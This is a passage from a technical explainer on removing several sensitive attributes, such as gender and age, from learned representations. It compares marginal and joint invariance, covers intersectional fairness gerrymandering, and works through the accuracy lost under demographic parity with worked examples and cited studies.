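# Removing several sensitive attributes at once from learned representations: joint invariance and its costs in accuracy

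## What does it mean to remove a sensitive attribute from a representation?

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that studies how to describe people numerically while leaving out traits such as gender, race or age. Many systems that make predictions about people work in two stages. An encoder turns the input (a CV, an X-ray, a row of census data) into a vector of numbers, called the person's representation, and one or more classifiers make predictions from it. In a deep neural network, the encoder is usually everything up to the last layer, and the last layer only computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives.

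A hospital might train one encoder and build a dozen diagnostic classifiers on its representations. Any information those representations contain about a patient is then available to all twelve classifiers, including sensitive attributes, which are traits the decisions should not depend on.

### Why a model encodes an attribute nobody supplied

Deleting the column that records a sensitive attribute does little if other columns are proxies for it. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ZIP codes, which are a proxy for ethnicity in the United States.

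In text, the stand-ins for a sensitive attribute are harder to list. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the biography, minus the sentence that states it. They also removed first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", and trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. On a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation, where guessing scores 50%, a simple model based on which words occur reached 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%. Words like "women", "husband" and "mother" were the most predictive, but so many other words correlated with gender that deleting them all was not feasible.

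Those gender classifiers learned directly from the text, so they show what remained in the input. To find out what a representation holds, researchers freeze the encoder, compute vectors for a set of people, and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the attribute from the vectors alone. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, did this with CheXzero, a chest X-ray model trained on images and clinical reports without demographic labels. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. On 480 X-rays balanced by sex, age and race, the probe reached 0.92 for female sex, 0.94 for ages 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three experienced radiologists did only marginally better than guessing when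 they predicted race from the same images.

A representation can encode a sensitive attribute partly because the attribute is visible in the data. Hearts change with age and differ by sex, and *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicted both accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Race was harder to predict, and the predictions seemed to rely on other known differences between the patient populations.

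A probe can recover a sensitive attribute partly because features that are useful for one task tend to be useful for others. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) probed for race in a network trained on everyday photographs, which had never processed a medical image. The AUCs were 0.77 to 0.79 depending on the racial group, about the same as for an encoder trained to detect chest disease. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75. A successful probe therefore shows that the attribute can be recovered from the representation, but not that the disease classifier uses it.

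### Independence, and what it guarantees

In this section, $S$ is the sensitive attribute, $Z$ is the representation, $Y$ is the true label in some task, and $\hat{Y}$ is a classifier's prediction of $Y$. In the strictest sense, removing $S$ means making $Z$ statistically independent of $S$. The representation then has the same distribution in every group, so an observer can't learn anything about $S$ from $Z$ by any method.

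Independence has a useful consequence. Take any classifier that reads only $Z$, and let $A$ be the set of representations to which it gives a positive prediction. Then for every group $s$

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s) = P(Z \in A \mid S=s)$$

$$= P(Z \in A).$$

The last expression does not contain $s$, so every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. This property is demographic parity, also known as statistical parity. The argument makes no assumption about how the classifier works, what it predicts or who trained it, which is why the approach appealed to people who had to release data for uses they could not foresee. A recipient who wanted to favour one group could not do it from $Z$ alone. (A recipient who can link $Z$ to other records on the same people still could.)

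Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, built the first learning method around this idea. They intended an impartial party to compute the representations and vendors to build whatever classifiers they like from them. Their encoder compares each person with a set of prototypes and outputs the probability of assigning the person to each one. Training minimises a weighted sum of three quantities: the difference between the groups' average probabilities, the error in reconstructing the input, and the error in predicting the label. To test whether the representations could be reused, they trained them on US census data with income as the task and gender as the sensitive attribute, then used them to predict age, which they had withheld from the encoder. Compared with a predictor using the raw input, accuracy fell by less than 7%, while the gender gap in positive predictions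 fell by more than 97%.

Two years later Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, replaced the fixed penalty with an adversary, a second network that learns to predict $S$ from $Z$ while the encoder is still in training. For a binary attribute the two networks optimise the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_{\text{encoder}} \; \max_{\text{adversary}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,S \log \mathrm{Adv}(Z) + (1-S)\log(1-\mathrm{Adv}(Z))\,\big].$$

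The expression is high when the adversary predicts well, so the encoder's updates move it towards representations on which the adversary predicts badly. Edwards and Storkey report that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if the adversary is too poor.

Both methods stop somewhere short of exact independence, and the standard measure of how far short is mutual information:

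$$I(Z;S) = \sum_{s} \int p(z,s)\,\log \frac{p(z,s)}{p(z)\,p(s)}\,dz .$$

The mutual information between $S$ and $Z$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $S$ from seeing $Z$. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. For an attribute that splits the population in half, its maximum is one bit, reached when $Z$ completely determines $S$. Mutual information is hard to estimate from vectors with hundreds of dimensions, so researchers often rely on weaker evidence.

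### From a failed probe to independence

The weakest evidence that an attribute has been removed is a failed probe, meaning that one kind of classifier, trained on one sample, could not predict the attribute better than guessing. Zemel and colleagues ran such a test on their own representations and pointed out that the result was specific to the predictor they had used. In *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, Chouldechova and Roth (2018) warn that if data are released on this basis, a later user with a more powerful model may recover the attribute. Information about the attribute that a probe can still recover is usually called leakage.

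Linear guardedness means that no linear predictor of $S$ from the representation achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this holds if and only if every group has the same mean representation. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, replacing each person's vector with their group's mean never increases a linear predictor's expected loss. If the group means are equal, this replacement makes all the vectors identical, so the predictor can only output a constant. The penalty on prototype probabilities in *Learning Fair Representations* pushed representations toward the same condition, since it drove the groups' average vectors together.

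Equal means are a much weaker condition than equal distributions. Suppose a representation is a single number that is $0$ for every woman, $-1$ for half the men and $+1$ for the other half. Both groups average zero, so the number linearly guards gender, but its square reveals everyone's gender without error. Demographic parity can also fail, since a classifier that accepts everyone above $0.5$ accepts half the men and no women. *LEACE* lists statistical parity for linear classifiers as equivalent to linear guardedness, but this parity only requires equal average scores, and groups with equal average scores can still be accepted at different rates once a threshold turns scores into decisions.

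He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that equalising group means on the data used to fit a method does not automatically equalise them for new people. They also show that an attribute can stay linearly readable among people who share the same true label even when the overall means agree. In their hospital data, chest X-ray representations with equalised means still revealed which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube.

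Full independence also prevents nonlinear classifiers from recovering the attribute, and recent work on concept erasure (editing a representation, usually after training, to remove an attribute) has moved towards it. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, argue that earlier erasure methods remained vulnerable to nonlinear adversaries because they did not fully capture the nonlinear dependence between representation and attribute. With several attributes, the definition must also specify whether $Z$ is to be independent of each one separately or of their combination. Even with a single attribute, exact independence does not specify what errors a predictor using $Z$ will make.

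### Leakage and group gaps

A group gap is the difference between groups in some measured rate, and the choice of rate matters a great deal. The invented example below has two groups of 100 applicants and a classifier meant to identify the qualified ones. The base rate is the share of a group whose true label is positive. The true positive rate is the share of qualified people the classifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people it accepts.

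| | Group A | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 30 |
| Positive predictions | 45 of 100 (45%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0 |
| True positive rate | 42 of 60 (70%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 20 |
| False positive rate | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 18 of 70 (25.7%) | 18.2 |
| Accuracy | 79 of 100 (79%) | 79 of 100 (79%) | 0 |

Demographic parity and equal accuracy both hold here. Equalized odds, which requires every group to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, does not hold, because a qualified member of group A is three times as likely to be turned down as a qualified member of group B. A perfect classifier would satisfy equalized odds, since it would make no errors in either group, but it would violate demographic parity by 30 percentage points.

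The conflict comes from differences in base rates. If both groups have true positive rate $t$ and false positive rate $f$, a group with base rate $b$ receives positive predictions at rate $bt + (1-b)f$, so the gap between groups A and B is $(b_A - b_B)(t - f)$. This gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if $t = f$, in which case the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. Real base rates often differ. In one of the two X-ray collections that Glocker and colleagues used, 27% of the scans from White patients showed pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), compared with 16% of those from Black patients.

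The table also shows why leakage and group gaps are different measurements. Treat the classifier's yes-or-no output as a one-bit representation. It is positive for 45% of each group, so it is exactly independent of group membership, and no probe could extract any information about group membership from it. The 20-point gap in true positive rates remains, but it can be detected only with the true labels. Of the 21 qualified people whom the classifier rejected, 18 belong to group A. Ruling out such a gap requires conditional invariance, meaning independence from the attribute among people with the same true label. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses different adversarial objectives for demographic parity and equalized odds.

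Leakage does not imply a gap either. In the biography study, one classifier working from unscrubbed text recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 points. But De-Arteaga and colleagues also found occupations with little or no gap where their neural network still gave weight to the word "women". In medical imaging, leakage and error gaps do tend to rise together. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained many chest X-ray models and compared how well a probe could read an attribute from each model with the size of that model's error gap. The correlation was 0.82 for age in models deciding whether an X-ray showed no disease, and 0.59 for sex in models detecting a collapsed lung. That is a good reason to suspect a model that leaks, though Yang and colleagues say that encoding an attribute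 does not necessarily make a model unfair, since it may not use what it encodes.

Giving everybody the same vector achieves perfect invariance, since a constant representation is independent of every attribute, but it makes the representation useless. Edwards and Storkey mention this as the trivial solution of their minimax problem. In the example above, the most accurate decision it allows is to reject all 200 applicants, which is right 55% of the time instead of 79%. This decision is right for 40% of group A and 70% of group B, so even total invariance does not close the gap in accuracy between the groups. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) excludes such solutions in its definition of perfect nonlinear guardedness, which requires that the representation have zero mutual information with the attribute and that no other deterministic representation independent of the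 attribute retain more information about the input. Even then, how much accuracy survives depends on how closely the attribute and the task are related.

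## Is removing each attribute the same as removing their combination?

Removing each attribute separately does not always remove their combination. A representation can be independent of gender and of age, yet have a different distribution for older women than for older men. Marginal invariance means that the representation is independent of each sensitive attribute taken alone. Joint invariance means that it is independent of all the attributes taken together, so its distribution is the same in every intersectional group (people who share the same value of every sensitive attribute).

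### The two-coin example

Let $A$ and $B$ be two independent sensitive attributes, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. For example, $A=1$ for women and $B=1$ for people over 60. Each of the four intersectional groups then makes up a quarter of the population. Let the representation $Z$ be a single bit that records whether $A$ and $B$ differ.

| Group | $A$ | $B$ | Share of population | $Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
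| Younger men | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Younger women | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Older women | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

Half the men, half the women, half the younger people and half the older people have $Z=1$, so $Z$ carries no information about gender alone or age alone. Yet it splits the four intersectional groups into two pairs without error. Someone guessing a person's group is right 25% of the time without $Z$ and 50% of the time with it. Someone who knows that the person is a woman can tell her age band from $Z$.

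The chain rule for mutual information shows where the leak is:

$$I(Z;A,B) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;B \mid A).$$

The left side is what $Z$ reveals about the pair of attributes. On the right, $I(Z;A)$ is what $Z$ reveals about $A$, and $I(Z;B\mid A)$ is what it reveals about $B$ to someone who already knows $A$. In the example $I(Z;A)=0$. To evaluate the other term, write $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty in a variable measured in bits. Among men alone, or women alone, $Z$ is a fair coin, which is one bit of uncertainty. Once $B$ is known as well, no uncertainty remains:

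$$I(Z;B\mid A) = H(Z\mid A) - H(Z\mid A,B) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

So $Z$ carries one of the two bits needed to identify a person's group, even though $I(Z;A)$ and $I(Z;B)$ are both zero and their sum would show no leakage.

The same problem occurs when the pattern is weaker. Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, give a noisy case in which a classifier accepts people with probability 3/4 if their two attributes differ and 1/4 if they match. Every marginal group has an acceptance rate of 1/2, but some intersectional groups are accepted three times as often as others. By the chain rule, the classifier's decision leaks about 0.19 bits of information about the combination of attributes.

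Equalising group means one attribute at a time doesn't help either. In the two-coin example, the average of $Z$ is already one half among men, women, younger people and older people, so $Z$ satisfies linear guardedness for gender and for age. But the averages in the four intersectional groups are 0, 1, 1 and 0.

Checking attributes in pairs is also not enough when there are more than two. Suppose the attributes are three independent fair coin flips, and let $Z$ record whether the number of heads is odd. Given any two of the flips, the number of heads is still equally likely to be odd or even, so $Z$ is independent of every pair of attributes, but all three together determine it.

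### Joint invariance implies marginal invariance

The implication does hold in the other direction. Men are a mixture of younger men and older men, and if both have the same distribution of representations, so does the mixture. For any set $W$ of representations,

$$P(Z\in W\mid A=a)=\sum_b P(Z\in W\mid A=a,B=b)\,P(B=b\mid A=a).$$

Joint invariance makes every $P(Z\in W\mid A=a,B=b)$ equal to $P(Z\in W)$. The weights $P(B=b\mid A=a)$ sum to one, so the weighted sum, $P(Z\in W\mid A=a)$, also equals $P(Z\in W)$ and doesn't depend on $a$. This holds however strongly the two attributes are related. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025) state the result for predictions and for every subset of the attributes, including single ones.

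The joint target can never allow higher accuracy than the marginal one, because every representation that meets the joint target also meets the marginal target.

An identity in Molina and Loiseau's paper measures how far the converse fails. They write it for a classifier's predictions, but it holds equally for a representation:

$$I(Z;A_1,\dots,A_k)=\sum_{i=1}^{k} I(Z;A_i)+C(A_1,\dots,A_k\mid Z)-C(A_1,\dots,A_k).$$

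Here $C$ is total correlation, which measures how strongly the attributes depend on one another and is zero exactly when they are mutually independent. Under marginal invariance the sum is zero, leaving only the increase in dependence among the attributes once $Z$ is known. In the two-coin example, gender and age are unrelated in the population, but among people with $Z=1$ each determines the other, so $C$ rises from 0 to 1 bit. Marginal invariance is therefore equivalent to joint invariance exactly when knowing $Z$ leaves the total correlation among the attributes unchanged.

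### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the best-known version of the two-coin example, with a classifier's decision instead of the representation. Race and gender are independent and evenly split, and the classifier accepts only black men and white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
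| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The classifier accepts men and women at equal rates, and black and white people at equal rates, but it never accepts black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering and stress that it can happen unintentionally. They add that if the true label is positive half the time, independently of race and gender, the classifier also has equal error rates across the groups defined by each attribute alone. Switching from demographic parity to equalized odds would therefore not expose the problem.

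Gerrymandering weakens the guarantee that made independent representations attractive to people who release data. Someone who receives a marginally invariant $Z$ may still be able to build the classifier in the table, which would pass both checks.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, tested whether this happens with ordinary data and training. They trained linear classifiers on four datasets, covering violent crime in US communities, bar exam results, school performance and income. One algorithm equalised false positive rates across the marginal groups only. They then searched its classifiers for subgroups with unusual false positive rates. A subgroup was any set of people whose weighted sum of sensitive attributes passed a threshold. On three of the four datasets, these classifiers were much less fair to subgroups than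 those from an algorithm that constrained the subgroups directly.

The exception was the bar exam data, where achieving marginal fairness was almost enough to achieve subgroup fairness too. Having few sensitive attributes does not by itself explain this, because the bar exam data had four, while the income data had only three and still showed a large difference between marginal and subgroup fairness. On the school data, tightening the marginal constraint had no consistent effect on subgroup fairness. All of these results were measured on the training data rather than on new people, and they concern decisions rather than representations.

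### How many groups there are

Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect classifier can treat every possible subgroup equally, because the people it misclassifies are themselves a subgroup, and it is wrong about all of them. The attributes therefore have to define the groups in advance.

Subramanian, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Debiasing Techniques for Intersectional Biases*, distinguish three ways of doing so. With $k$ binary attributes there are $2k$ marginal groups, such as women or people over 60. There are $2^k$ intersectional groups, which fix every attribute. If any attribute may also be left unspecified, each has three settings, which gives $3^k$ combinations. One of them leaves everything open and describes the whole population, so $3^k-1$ groups remain. (Subramanian and colleagues write $3^k$, but the 8 and 80 groups they use for two and four attributes leave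 out the whole population.)

The table assumes independent, evenly split attributes. A marginal group then always contains half the people, or 5,000 out of 10,000.

| Attributes | Marginal groups | Intersectional groups | Groups with attributes optional | People per intersectional group, out of 10,000 | People per intersectional group, in a training batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2,500 | 64 |
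| 4 | 8 | 16 | 80 | 625 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 64 | 728 | 156 | 4 |

For exact invariance the $2^k$ groups are enough, because every larger group is a mixture of them. The $3^k-1$ groups matter when invariance is only approximate and someone has to report the size of the remaining gaps. Facebook's rules on hate speech, which Kearns and colleagues cite, used the larger list. As ProPublica described them in 2017, the rules protected any group that a combination of protected attributes could define. They covered at least eight attributes, including race, sex, religious affiliation and disability. Even with two values each, eight attributes make 6,560 groups.

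Combined groups are closest in size when each attribute is evenly split. Suppose instead that one person in ten has the rarer value of each attribute, and that the attributes are still independent. Among 10,000 people, about 100 have both rarer values when there are two attributes, and about one has all the rarer values when there are four. With six, we would expect only one such person in a million. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) found that CelebA, a large collection of face photographs with labelled attributes, has hundreds of times as many images of women labelled "not chubby" as of women labelled "chubby", an imbalance that involves only two attributes.

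Even a large dataset can lack records for some combinations of attributes. Molina and Loiseau note that anti-discrimination law typically covers 10 to 20 attributes. They took 2,458,285 records from the 1990 US census and trained a classifier to predict poverty, but some combinations of attributes and predictions had no records, so they had to work with subsets of eight attributes.

Checking the groups is also computationally hard. Kearns and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can always find an unfairly treated group among all combinations of attributes. But they also found that ordinary learning methods could find such groups well enough on their data.

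### A direct test on face images

One recent method lets us compare the two targets while holding most other things fixed. In *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*, Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026) work with encoders that learn from images without task labels, by giving similar representations to different crops of the same image. On its own, this objective can be met by giving every image the same representation, which is useless. A common remedy is to push the representations as a whole towards a fixed distribution, such as points spread evenly over a sphere.

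That remedy does nothing to mix the groups. Men could fill one half of the sphere and women the other, and the overall spread would still be even. Unbiased Open World regularization therefore pushes each group's representations towards the same target separately. With $\mathcal{G}$ for the set of groups, $Z_g$ for the representations of group $g$, and $T$ for the target, the training loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{agree}}+\lambda\Big[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}D(Z_g,T)+\alpha\,D(Z,T)\Big].$$

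The term $L_{\text{agree}}$ is small when crops of the same image get similar representations, and $D$ measures the distance between a set of representations and the target. In the face experiments, $D$ compares the average similarity between pairs of points with what it would be if the points were spread evenly. The last term applies the target to the whole batch, which makes training more stable when some groups are small.

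Nicollier and colleagues prove that if every group's representations follow $T$ exactly, the representation is independent of group membership. The proof takes one line. For any region $W$ of the sphere,

$$P(Z\in W,\,S=s)=P(Z\in W\mid S=s)\,P(S=s)=T(W)\,P(S=s),$$

and since $T(W)$ is the same for every group, it is also the overall probability of $W$. A joint probability that factors in this way is the definition of independence.

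The result applies to whatever $S$ stands for, so the kind of invariance depends on the choice of groups. Joint conditioning treats gender and age as one attribute with four values and matches all four intersectional groups to the target. Separate conditioning matches men and women to the target in one term, and younger and older people in another. It can miss information about the combination, as in the two-coin example. If younger men and older women are placed on the left half of a circle, and older men and younger women on the right half, each marginal group covers the circle evenly. Both terms are then at their minimum, but the side of the circle still reveals one bit about the combination.

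For the test, Nicollier and colleagues trained encoders on CelebA using its "Male" and "Young" labels, froze the encoders, and fitted a simple classifier to predict a third label, "Attractive". They measured gaps by equalized odds. The figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Groups matched to the target | Accuracy | Gender gap | Age gap | Gap across the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
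| None (whole population only) | 80.1 | 31.2 | 20.1 | 29.0 |
| Gender only | 75.9 | 6.4 | 17.9 | 13.0 |
| Gender and age separately | 77.7 | 26.1 | 15.7 | 22.9 |
| Gender and age jointly | 75.2 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 12.8 |

Joint conditioning reduced the four-group gap by about 10 points more than separate conditioning did, but its accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Nicollier and colleagues take this as evidence that joint conditioning catches disparities that separate constraints miss. They caution that they weighted the attributes equally in the separate version, and that tuning those weights might have improved it. They also correctly note that no choice of weights would guarantee joint independence.

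The caveat matters because the separate version mostly failed to remove each attribute separately. It left a gender gap of 26.1 points, compared with 6.4 when conditioning on gender alone. Gerrymandering would produce small gaps on gender and on age but a large one across their combinations. The gender-only row also supports the caveat. It ignores age, yet its four-group gap is within 0.2 points of the joint version's, well inside the variation between runs, and its accuracy is slightly higher. Joint conditioning did have the smallest age gap of the four rows.

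The measurements are also limited in two ways. First, the four-group figure must be some kind of average, because in the first row it is 29.0, below the gender gap of 31.2. The widest difference between intersectional groups can't be smaller than the gap between men and women, whose rates are averages over those same groups. An average can look acceptable while one group does badly. Second, the test measured gaps in a classifier's errors, not leakage, so we can't tell from these numbers how close any of the encoders came to joint invariance.

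The proposition's proof also does not cover the encoder output used in the experiment. The researchers applied the training target to the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder, then discarded that network and used the encoder's own output. Nicollier and colleagues suggest this mismatch as one possible reason why, in a separate run from random initial weights, the gender gap rose from 3.2% at epoch 49 to 31.7% at epoch 200.

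### When marginal invariance may be enough

Most recent work on several attributes argues for removing their combination. Lee and colleagues reject a sum of separate penalties, one per attribute, because it misses dependence on the combination, and they instead penalise dependence on all the attributes at once. Monnier and colleagues define fairness as zero mutual information with the whole list of attributes. In concept erasure, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) warn in *KINDER* that fairness on each attribute separately can hide violations in subgroups. They list seven earlier erasure methods, none with reported results on intersectional groups.

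The main argument for accepting a weaker guarantee is that an intersectional group may have no members in the data, while a marginal group is large enough to measure. Kearns and colleagues, who argue for subgroup fairness, deal with this by multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A group that makes up 1% of the population then contributes at most 0.01, even if the classifier rejects all its members and accepts everyone else. Molina and Loiseau object that this permits very unfair treatment of tiny groups, which are often the ones that need protection. But they also doubt that a guarantee for every conceivable group is worth any loss in predictive performance. They propose limiting how much of the population may face a gap above some threshold, and suggest that it may be possible to directly compensate the few people affected.

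Molina and Loiseau also prove that marginal measurements are sufficient in one case. If the attributes are mutually independent, and remain so among people who receive the same prediction, then the worst ratio between intersectional groups is at most the product of the worst ratios on the single attributes. Exact marginal parity then gives exact intersectional parity, but small deviations from parity can compound. With ten attributes that each have a worst ratio of 1.1, the bound allows a ratio of almost 2.6 between two intersectional groups. Molina and Loiseau consider the independence conditions too strong to expect in practice.

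Experiments on decisions give some support to both sides. Subramanian and colleagues trained a classifier to detect hate speech in tweets, with the gender, age, location and race of the people tweeting as the sensitive attributes. They limited how far each group's true positive rate could stray from the overall rate, applying the limits either to the 8 marginal groups or to all 80 groups, and compared the fairest models that lost at most 10% of predictive performance during development. Without limits, the rates of the 80 groups differed from the overall rate by 10.2 points on average and 33.8 at worst. Limits on the marginal groups reduced these figures to 3.1 and 27.4, while limits on all 80 reduced them to 4.7 and 15.0. The marginal limits therefore look better for the average group but much worse for the worst-treated one. On a second task, distinguishing nurses from surgeons by their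 biographies, with gender and economic status as the attributes, marginal limits did at least as well on both measures.

A compromise is to protect only some combinations. Molina and Loiseau describe a procedure for estimating intersectional gaps that starts with each attribute on its own and merges attributes into blocks while every resulting group still contains data. At each step it picks the merger that leaves the blocks closest to independent. Six binary attributes make 64 groups when all are combined, but three blocks of two make only 12, the same number as the marginal target. Invariance to each block would rule out the two-coin pattern within a block, but not between attributes in different blocks.

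## How much accuracy must be lost in the best case?

If a decision must be independent of a sensitive attribute but the true label is not, even an ideal classifier will misclassify some people. The number of these unavoidable errors depends on how much base rates differ between groups, and adding sensitive attributes can raise it but never lower it. Any further errors come from imperfect methods and may disappear as methods improve.

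### The base-rate bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that under demographic parity the error rates of two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. To see why, take a group with base rate $b$ that receives positive predictions at rate $r$. If $r$ is higher than $b$, at least $r-b$ of the group are false positives. If $r$ is lower, at least $b-r$ are false negatives. Either way the group's error rate $e$ is at least $|b-r|$. Demographic parity gives both groups the same $r$, and therefore

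$$e_0+e_1 \;\ge\; |b_0-r|+|r-b_1| \;\ge\; |b_0-b_1|.$$

The proof uses only these rates, so the bound holds for every encoder and every classifier.

In the example of 200 applicants from the first section, the base rates were 60% and 30%, so under demographic parity the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 30 percentage points, and at least one must be 15% or higher. The classifier had an error rate of 21% in each group, for a sum of 42 points. An ideal classifier could accept the same 45% of each group with an error rate of 15% in each, by rejecting 15 qualified people in group A and accepting 15 unqualified people in group B.

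The bound weights the two groups equally, whatever their size, so it can look very different from overall accuracy. Suppose group B is a tenth of the population. The solution with the fewest errors overall is then to accept exactly the qualified 60% of group A, and to accept 60% of group B. The overall error rate is 3%, but all of the errors fall on group B, where 30% of people get the wrong decision.

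If parity holds only approximately, the lower bound falls by the size of the remaining gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Zhao and Gordon's bound is a minimum for total error, not for the error that parity adds. In their census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, which gives a bound of 19.7 points. An ordinary network with no fairness constraint already had error rates for the two groups that summed to 27.5 points, so the bound alone did not imply that parity would reduce accuracy. Equal accuracy across groups, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) presents as an alternative to demographic parity, never rules out a perfect classifier.

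### Two examples with four groups

Joint invariance gives every intersectional group the same rate of positive predictions, so each group $g$ has an error rate of at least $|b_g-r|$. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, derived the exact minimum error under demographic parity for any number of groups. When the features reveal a yes-or-no label perfectly, their formula reduces to

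$$\text{minimum error}=\min_{r}\;\sum_g w_g\,|b_g-r|,$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. The best $r$ is a weighted median of the base rates. The result assumes that the classifier knows each person's group and may make some decisions at random. A classifier without that knowledge may do worse.

The same minimum loss of accuracy applies to jointly invariant representations, at least for a single task, because the best classifier's yes-or-no output is one. That output would be of little use for any other task because it is only one bit.

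Marginal base rates are averages of intersectional ones, so the largest gap between intersectional groups is always at least as large as the largest marginal gap, and it can be much larger.

Suppose that four intersectional groups are equally large and that the features reveal everyone's true label. In the first case, 30% of younger men and older women are qualified, and 70% of older men and younger women are. Half of the men, half of the women, half of the younger people and half of the older people are then qualified. A perfect classifier satisfies demographic parity on gender and on age, so marginal parity costs nothing. Joint parity requires one rate $r$ for all four groups, and for any $r$ between 0.3 and 0.7 the average error is

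$$\tfrac14\big[\,2(r-0.3)+2(0.7-r)\,\big]=0.20.$$

In the second case, the base rates are 20% for younger men, 50% for older men and younger women, and 80% for older women. For each requirement, the table shows one solution that loses the least accuracy possible.

| Rates in % | Younger men | Older men | Younger women | Older women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1:** base rate | 30 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 50 |
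| Error, parity on gender and on age | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error, joint parity | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Case 2:** base rate | 20 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Error, parity on gender only | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Error, joint parity | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 15 |

In case 2, parity on gender alone already forces an average error rate of at least 15%, because 35% of men and 65% of women are qualified. Joint parity does not raise this minimum, but it prevents the designer from spreading the errors evenly, as parity on gender alone allows. Younger men and older women must have the same acceptance rate under joint parity, although their base rates differ by 60 points, so at least one of these groups has an error rate of 30% or more.

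Requiring parity on gender and on age separately also lowers accuracy by 15% in case 2. With four equal groups, those two requirements together mean that younger men and older women must have the same acceptance rate. In case 2, being older raises the base rate by 30 points for both men and women, whereas in case 1 it raises the rate by 40 points for men and lowers it by 40 for women, and these effects cancel in every marginal average.

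In case 1, the designer also chooses how errors are distributed among the groups. At $r=0.5$ every group has an error rate of 20%. At $r=0.3$ the average is the same, but 40% of older men and younger women are qualified people whom the classifier turns down, and nobody else benefits, which is called levelling down. The loss of accuracy also depends on group sizes. If younger men and older women each made up 5% of the population and the other two groups 45% each, marginal parity would still require no loss of accuracy, and joint parity would reduce average accuracy by only 4 percentage points. The most accurate solution would make all its errors in the two small groups, at an error rate of 40%.

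The most accurate classifier that satisfies marginal constraints may still need a different rule for each intersectional group, as Yang, Cisse and Koyejo (2020) showed in *Fairness with Overlapping Groups*. Even if the goal is only marginal parity, losing as little accuracy as possible may therefore require data on combinations of the sensitive attributes.

### When the features do not settle the label

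Real features rarely determine the label, and when they don't, the loss in accuracy depends on more than base rates. Xian and colleagues analyze this case using the distribution of each group's probabilities of a positive label. They show that parity can reduce accuracy even when base rates are equal.

For example, suppose half of group A is qualified and the features show exactly who. In group B, a quarter are certainly qualified and everyone else has a 1/3 chance of being qualified, so half of this group is qualified too. The most accurate classifier accepts 50% of A and 25% of B. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate way to reach parity is to accept another 25% of B. Each of these extra acceptances is wrong with probability 2/3, whereas a rejection would be wrong with probability 1/3. Group B's error rate therefore rises from 25% to 33%, even though the base-rate bound is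 zero.

### How much information can survive perfect erasure

Someone who releases representations for unknown future tasks can't compute a base-rate bound for each one. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) instead ask how much information about the original representation $X$ can survive in an erased representation $Z$. They assume that $X$ takes finitely many values, more than the attribute $S$ does, and that the eraser receives $X$ but not $S$. They also assume that each value of $X$ occurs in only one group, so $X$ determines $S$. The attribute may have any finite number of values, so it can represent a combination such as gender and age.

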